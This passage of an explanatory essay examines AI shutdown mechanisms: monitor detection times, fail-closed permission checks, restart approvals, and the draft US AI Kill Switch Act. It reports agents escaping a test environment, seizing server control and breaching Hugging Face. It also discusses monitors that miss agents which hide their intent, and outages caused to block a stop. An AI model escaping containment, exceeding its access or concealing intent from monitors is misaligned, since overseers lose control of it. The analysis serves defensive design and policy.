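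Detection therefore took 12 minutes, and everything after it took 152. If staff had decided after 30 minutes and stopped the run 35 seconds later, it would have ended before 10:33. Control Room would have saved most of those two and a half hours if staff had already decided to stop the run and were struggling to do it, but almost none if they were still deciding.

The team could pause the job first and investigate afterwards. If monitors raise 50 severe alerts a month and only one is real, pausing each job for 30 minutes would interrupt 25 hours of work a month. Investigating first would give the one dangerous agent up to 30 more minutes, in which it could issue 900 commands at one every two seconds. For research jobs, which can usually resume, pausing first seems clearly better.

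It is less clear when a single job occupies thousands of expensive processors or when alerts are far more frequent. Frequent false alarms could also tempt staff to loosen the monitor's rules, as they could with Sentry.

OpenAI is moving towards automatic shutdown. Its monitors can already order Control Room to stop a job, according to The Insider, and in the August report OpenAI promised a system that ends evaluations if the paged staff don't respond. *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that OpenAI told 31 members of Congress in September, while Congress was considering an AI Kill Switch Act, that it was working towards fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases.

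### When nobody notices

The formula assumes that somebody detects the problem. Anthropic tested its own monitoring against 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. Axios reports that the monitoring never caught 20 of the attacks and reliably caught only eight. For those 20, a fast stop command doesn't help until someone notices the harm another way.

OpenAI's tests look more encouraging. When it replayed the July incident with its new monitors, they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so catching it again is a fairly easy test. Diario TI's *OpenAI* notes that no independent validation has appeared.

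In July the monitors for misaligned behaviour weren't switched on in the evaluations where the incident began. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. It estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the inference being monitored.

Monitors also depend partly on what the model reveals. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model is easier to monitor if its written reasoning states its intention to cheat than if it leaves this out. A stop that relies on the monitor may therefore work worst against agents that conceal their intentions. This is a good reason to give operators, and outsiders who suspect an attack, an easy way to raise the alarm themselves.

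### British advice on emergency controls

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published practical advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026. Formal guidance will eventually replace this interim advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that the NCSC wants organisations to keep an emergency shutdown so they can rapidly "pull the plug" on an agent that behaves unexpectedly.

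Each organisation then has to decide how many minutes "rapidly" means for its own systems. A company whose agent can place six orders a minute might decide it can tolerate 60 mistaken orders. It would then have ten minutes to detect the problem, decide to stop the agent and wait for its credentials to expire, which rules out one-hour tokens unless the supplier can revoke them sooner.

The August advice also covers instructions to agents, which should state when an agent must stop and ask for approval, but DIGIT quotes the NCSC's warning not to "rely on prompting alone". One reason is that an agent on a long task may lose an important instruction when it condenses its earlier messages. A "stop" typed into a chat could be lost in the same way. Such a message is worth trying, but it isn't an override channel, because it works only if the agent obeys.

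Another recommendation is to make each action traceable to a particular system or user, which helps investigators and lets operators revoke access more precisely. Before its July incident, OpenAI had given many research workloads the same login to an internal server. If 200 agents share a login and one misbehaves, revoking the login interrupts all 200, so an operator may hesitate to do it. With separate logins, the operator can cut off only the agent that misbehaved.

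In earlier guidance, the NCSC told organisations to decide before deployment who owns an agent, who approves its access, who monitors it and who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. This would have been relevant on 27 June, when OpenAI's on-call staff had to judge whether to stop an evaluation that another team was running. A named person with clear authority might still have made the wrong decision, but everyone would have known who was responsible for making it.

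### If the permission check breaks down

Control Room fails closed. If it crashes or an intruder tampers with it, the engines reject every request until it recovers. The Insider reports that this already applied to research on frontier models when OpenAI announced the system, and that the company planned to extend it to other research within days.

In research, failing closed mostly means lost time. A checking service that is unavailable 0.1% of the time would interrupt work for almost nine hours a year. If the engines failed open, work would continue during those hours, but nobody could stop it through the service.

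Anyone who expects a deliberate attack should prefer a check that fails closed because, as with chip licences, an agent or intruder may cause an outage on purpose to block a stop. The case for failing open assumes that emergencies happen at random times. A team with four a year would then have only about a 0.4% chance of at least one beginning during an outage.

The strongest argument against failing closed is that it can interrupt services people depend on. If an agent helps a hospital find patients' records, refusing all its requests for nine hours a year might delay treatment. Failing closed also lets a saboteur stop everything at once just by disabling the checker. Customers would notice an outage much more than researchers, who can rerun an experiment the next day.

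A designer can decide separately for each kind of action whether it may proceed when the checker is unavailable. OpenAI advises developers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to review each action before it runs, hold unclear or risky changes for human approval, and block actions when the review is unavailable. The hospital's agent could follow the same rule for prescriptions but continue to display records while the checker is down. Pharmacists would then handle the prescriptions, so the hospital has to keep enough pharmacists who can work without the agent.

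A grace period is another compromise, with the same trade-off as a longer chip licence. If the agent can continue for ten minutes on its last valid permission, a stop the team orders during an outage might take up to ten minutes longer to work. That delay may be acceptable for a hospital, since most network faults are harmless, but probably not for an agent with access to the company's bank account.

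Whatever the designer chooses, staff will want a way round a broken checker:

model output ⇐ permission from the checker OR the bypass

An intruder who obtains the bypass can ignore every stop, so the bypass should require more than one person's approval, alert the whole team and expire automatically. Operators must also be able to repair the checker without using an agent that it has just stopped.

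### Starting again

OpenAI resumed its security evaluations too soon at least once in July. On 5 July, after finding that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal server, it took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It rebuilt the server, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet through the new server, using a weakness that OpenAI didn't yet know about.

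The repairs fixed the weaknesses but did not change the agents' behaviour. When the leaders responsible for OpenAI's response approved a restart, they lacked the most important information for that decision. OpenAI says they weren't aware at that point how significant the agents' communication with one another was.

OpenAI was more careful after 20 July. It cleared models to run again one workload at a time, with restrictions on their networks and prompts, and didn't automatically clear even lower-risk security evaluations. After the September incident, it paused training of its most capable models, then resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider. *Managing frontier AI risk* says that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

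The August report also includes a commitment to clarify who may pause an activity and who may approve restarting it. The people who want the results shouldn't approve a restart alone, because every hour of delay hurts them, while a hidden fault may not. Restarting should take more approvals than stopping, as with the stop console.

The approvers need evidence about the agent as well as the repaired system. They should know why the agent misbehaved, which credentials and copies it had, whether the team has replaced any signing key it could read, and what is still in its queues. In the example with one-hour tokens, the agent lost access after its 630th order. If it returns with a new token and the old script, the supplier will receive another order within ten seconds.

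## Who may order a shutdown, and how the order is secured

So far, the person who stops an AI system has worked for the company that runs it. But a company may not want to stop a system that earns it money, or may not have noticed that anything is wrong. Some lawmakers therefore want a government official to be able to order a stop. Like other override channels, a government order can fail in two ways. The company might obey a forged order, or a genuine order might not stop the system.

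### The AI Kill Switch Act

In the US, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow down or stop an AI system. The department would have no direct access to the developer's servers and no universal switch, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The developer would carry out the order itself:

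forced stop ⇐ official order AND company obeys AND stop command works

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends in early January. Otherwise, somebody will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

A draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), dated ten days before the bill was introduced, would cover developers that meet two conditions. The developer must have earned at least $500 million in the previous year from an AI system it offers to others, and the computing used to develop that system must be worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The department would update these definitions every year. It might need to, because if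 cloud prices halved, computing that had cost $150 million would cost $75 million, and the system developed with it could drop out of scope.

The developer would have to keep the ability to do four things:

- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access to the system
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the developer or the department considers risky
- shut the system down.

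A safety team may also need to revoke the credentials an agent has collected or undo its actions, which the list doesn't mention. In the supplier example, the developer of the underlying model could cut off the agent's output and truthfully confirm that it had obeyed the department, while the script on a customer's server kept placing an order every ten seconds.

### When the department could act

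Before ordering a shutdown, the secretary of homeland security would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. They also include a system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor, pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

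Interference with a lawful instruction to shut down a system can also trigger the department's power. The draft doesn't specify who has to interfere, so an intruder who locked the operators out of their stop console might trigger it.

The draft sets these deadlines:

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Developer reports a covered incident | 15 days after learning of it |
| Developer confirms that it has carried out an order | "As soon as practicable" |
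| Developer asks the secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order |
| Secretary decides | Five days after the request |
| Developer asks a federal appeals court to review the order | 60 days after the order |

If the department first learned of an incident from a report on the 15th day, the agent in the supplier example could have sent 129,600 orders by then. The power therefore can't replace the developer's own monitoring. It is more useful when a developer knows about a danger but continues anyway, or when someone outside the company reports the danger.

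The bill's shutdown power would not appear to cover a repeat of the incident its sponsors cite, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. A covered incident has to happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face during an internal security test. Broadband Breakfast adds that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, while the breach involved a model OpenAI hadn't released.

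The testing exception arguably would not cover the agents, because the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and they had left theirs. But the draft doesn't define "other structured testing", so a developer's lawyers could dispute the shutdown order while the agents were still outside that environment. Congress could settle this by ending the exception as soon as a system reaches a computer outside the test.

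### Recognising a genuine order

The draft contains no procedure for verifying an order and no requirement to protect the shutdown capability from misuse. The department could add both in the rules it would have to write within 90 days of the bill becoming law. Without them, each developer would have to decide for itself what to do when a stranger calls at three in the morning and claims to speak for the department:

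stop ⇐ company's decision OR genuine order OR forged order that staff believe

The caller in the Clorox case allegedly obtained passwords just by asking. An impostor claiming to have a federal order could also threaten the employee's company with a fine of $20 million a day.

A call-back to a number agreed in advance would stop most such impostors, but it would also delay genuine orders. Suppose the call-back takes ten minutes, and obeying a forged order at once takes the service offline for three hours. If forged and genuine orders are equally common, skipping the call-back makes sense only if a minute of the dangerous system running does more than 18 times as much harm as a minute of outage. That could be true of an agent attacking a power grid. In that case, the developer could block the system's riskiest actions immediately and call back before shutting down the rest.

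A digital signature would be faster to check and harder to fake than a voice. Developers would check it against a public key that the department had given them in person. The order should name the system and the action required, so that nobody can pass off an order to slow down one model as an order to shut down another. It also needs a serial number and an expiry date, or an attacker could copy a genuine order and resend it a year later.

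Anyone who stole the department's key could send valid orders to every covered developer. Using the key should therefore require a quorum of officials, and a person at each developer should read the order before anyone acts on it. Stopping systems automatically once the signature is verified would save a few minutes, but it would let a thief with the key halt the country's largest AI services at once.

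Developers should apply stricter checks to a message that lifts a shutdown order than to the order itself, for the same reasons that restarting an agent should take more approvals than stopping it.

A signature proves that an order came from the department but not that it is justified. The draft requires the secretary to consult two other officials, but neither can veto the decision. That is probably right for a slowdown, since a single operator should also be able to pause an agent. A full shutdown of a service that millions of people use is a bigger step, and Congress could require a second official to approve it.

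### Checking that the system has stopped

After a developer confirms that it has obeyed, the department must verify this through an audit, operating data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. This is one of the draft's better features, because a developer can sincerely confirm a shutdown that didn't work, as the cancelled Azure job that later returned its full answer shows. The developer must also preserve the model's weights and records, so investigators can study the system and the developer can restore it if the order was a mistake.

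The draft requires no drill before an emergency, although the department might add one by rule. It also excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the developer corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. If a stop command had been broken for a year, the developer might discover this only when an order arrived, and could then avoid a penalty by repairing it within 30 days. Regular tests, like those for emergency accounts, would find the fault sooner.

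Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The larger fine is severe for the smallest developer the bill covers, which earns about $1.4 million a day from its system. But a developer that earns $50 billion a year would lose about $137 million a day by obeying a full shutdown, so the fine alone gives it little reason to comply. A fine set as a share of revenue would avoid this problem. The attorney general could also sue, and a judge's order would probably give the developer a stronger reason to comply.

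### Reversing a mistaken order

A request for reconsideration doesn't suspend the order. If the developer uses its full 48 hours and the secretary takes the full five days, the system stays restricted for a week before the department has to rule on the request. If the secretary doesn't answer by then, the request fails. The developer can go to the federal appeals court in Washington, but the draft sets no deadline for the court's decision.

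Keeping the order in force is sensible, since a developer could otherwise restart a dangerous system just by objecting. The rule about silence makes the procedure fail closed, as Control Room does, but it is harder to defend because a missed deadline at the department is not evidence that a system is dangerous.

The draft also sets no expiry date for orders and doesn't specify who lifts them. An order could instead lapse after three days unless the secretary renewed it with written reasons. The developer would still need its own approvals before restarting the system, so it wouldn't restart automatically when an order expired.

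### A button for companies only

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that the bill would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the US, but the developer, rather than the government, would decide whether to use it. On 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected.

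Kennedy's approach removes the risk of forged government orders, because developers would have no government orders to obey. It doesn't help if the developer makes the wrong decision, as OpenAI's staff did when they let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June. A legal duty to have a switch would not have helped that day, because the staff could already have stopped the evaluation.

Another House bill, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The secretary could use this power before any harm had occurred. If Congress passed both House bills, two departments could issue orders. A developer would have to recognise orders from both, and an impostor could imitate either.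 The departments would also need a rule for cases where one wanted a system shut down and the other saw no danger.

### California and the European Union

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on AI on 18 September 2026. It gave state officials until 16 November to report on whether a mandatory kill switch for the most advanced models is feasible, but did not impose one (The Korea Times, *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'*, 2026). In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*).

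The order also asks officials to consider placing independent auditors inside AI companies. An on-site auditor could watch the developer test its stop command several times a year, which would fill the gap that the federal draft leaves before an emergency. The auditor's access would also need limits, because an impostor might find it easier to pose as an auditor than as an operator.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help to run power grids, to design them so that they can be stopped. The people overseeing a system must be able to intervene or use a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

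Article 14 gives the decision to stop a system to a person assigned to oversee it, who normally works for the organisation that uses it. That person can act much faster than a government department and knows what depends on the system. But the article sets no time limit for the halt and doesn't specify how to verify the identity of the person who orders it, so a company could comply even if anyone could get into the stop console through the help desk.

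### The case for a legal duty

Lieu and Moran argue that no rule currently requires developers of powerful models to keep a working means of intervening. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, adds that no law guarantees that companies can shut down a system that escapes human control. OpenAI built Control Room voluntarily, but a company can drop a voluntary system when it becomes expensive, and a competitor may never build one.

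The sponsors also want a power designed for shutdowns. They complain that the Commerce Department had to use export law "awkwardly" to shut down two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Tom's Hardware describes the action more narrowly, as export controls that barred foreign nationals from the models. A developer that can't tell which users such an order covers may have to cut off everybody, so the ability to suspend particular users matters.

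This is a strong case for requiring developers to have a stop command and prove that it works. It is less clear that an official should be able to order its use, because the official will usually know less than the developer and act later. The reason to allow it is that a developer may refuse or delay, which is hard to rule out when stopping costs the developer $137 million a day.

### What the objections mean for the design

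A developer can stop the models on its own servers, but not a copy that a thief or another company runs elsewhere. To stop those copies, an order would have to go to the cloud provider or whoever else controls the computers, and each recipient would need a way to verify it. The developer would also need a current list of where its models run. Without one, it could easily miss a legal deadline for shutting down, as OpenAI's late discovery of a remaining checkpoint in July suggests.

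Stopping a model can also disrupt services people need. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The revenue threshold in Lieu's bill would exclude most such software, but many medical products could still depend on a large developer's model. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the same concern about business continuity.

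The draft partly addresses this. Orders must be proportionate, and the department must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules. It must also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving its users to a backup or an earlier version. A backup helps only if somebody has tested it with real traffic, and an earlier version may share the fault that led to the order. A hospital that relies on a model should therefore know how to work without it for at least a week, which is how long a mistaken order could last.

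Abuse is the hardest objection to address with technology, because the abuser may hold a valid key and the legal authority to use it. An official might restrict a company for political reasons, or have it suspend a critic's account on the pretext that the critic broke its terms of service. The draft would make such abuse harder to hide by requiring the developer to notify affected users as far as practicable and the secretary to report every order to Congress. However, it sets no deadline for the report. Congress could require it within a day, so that people can object while the order is still in force.
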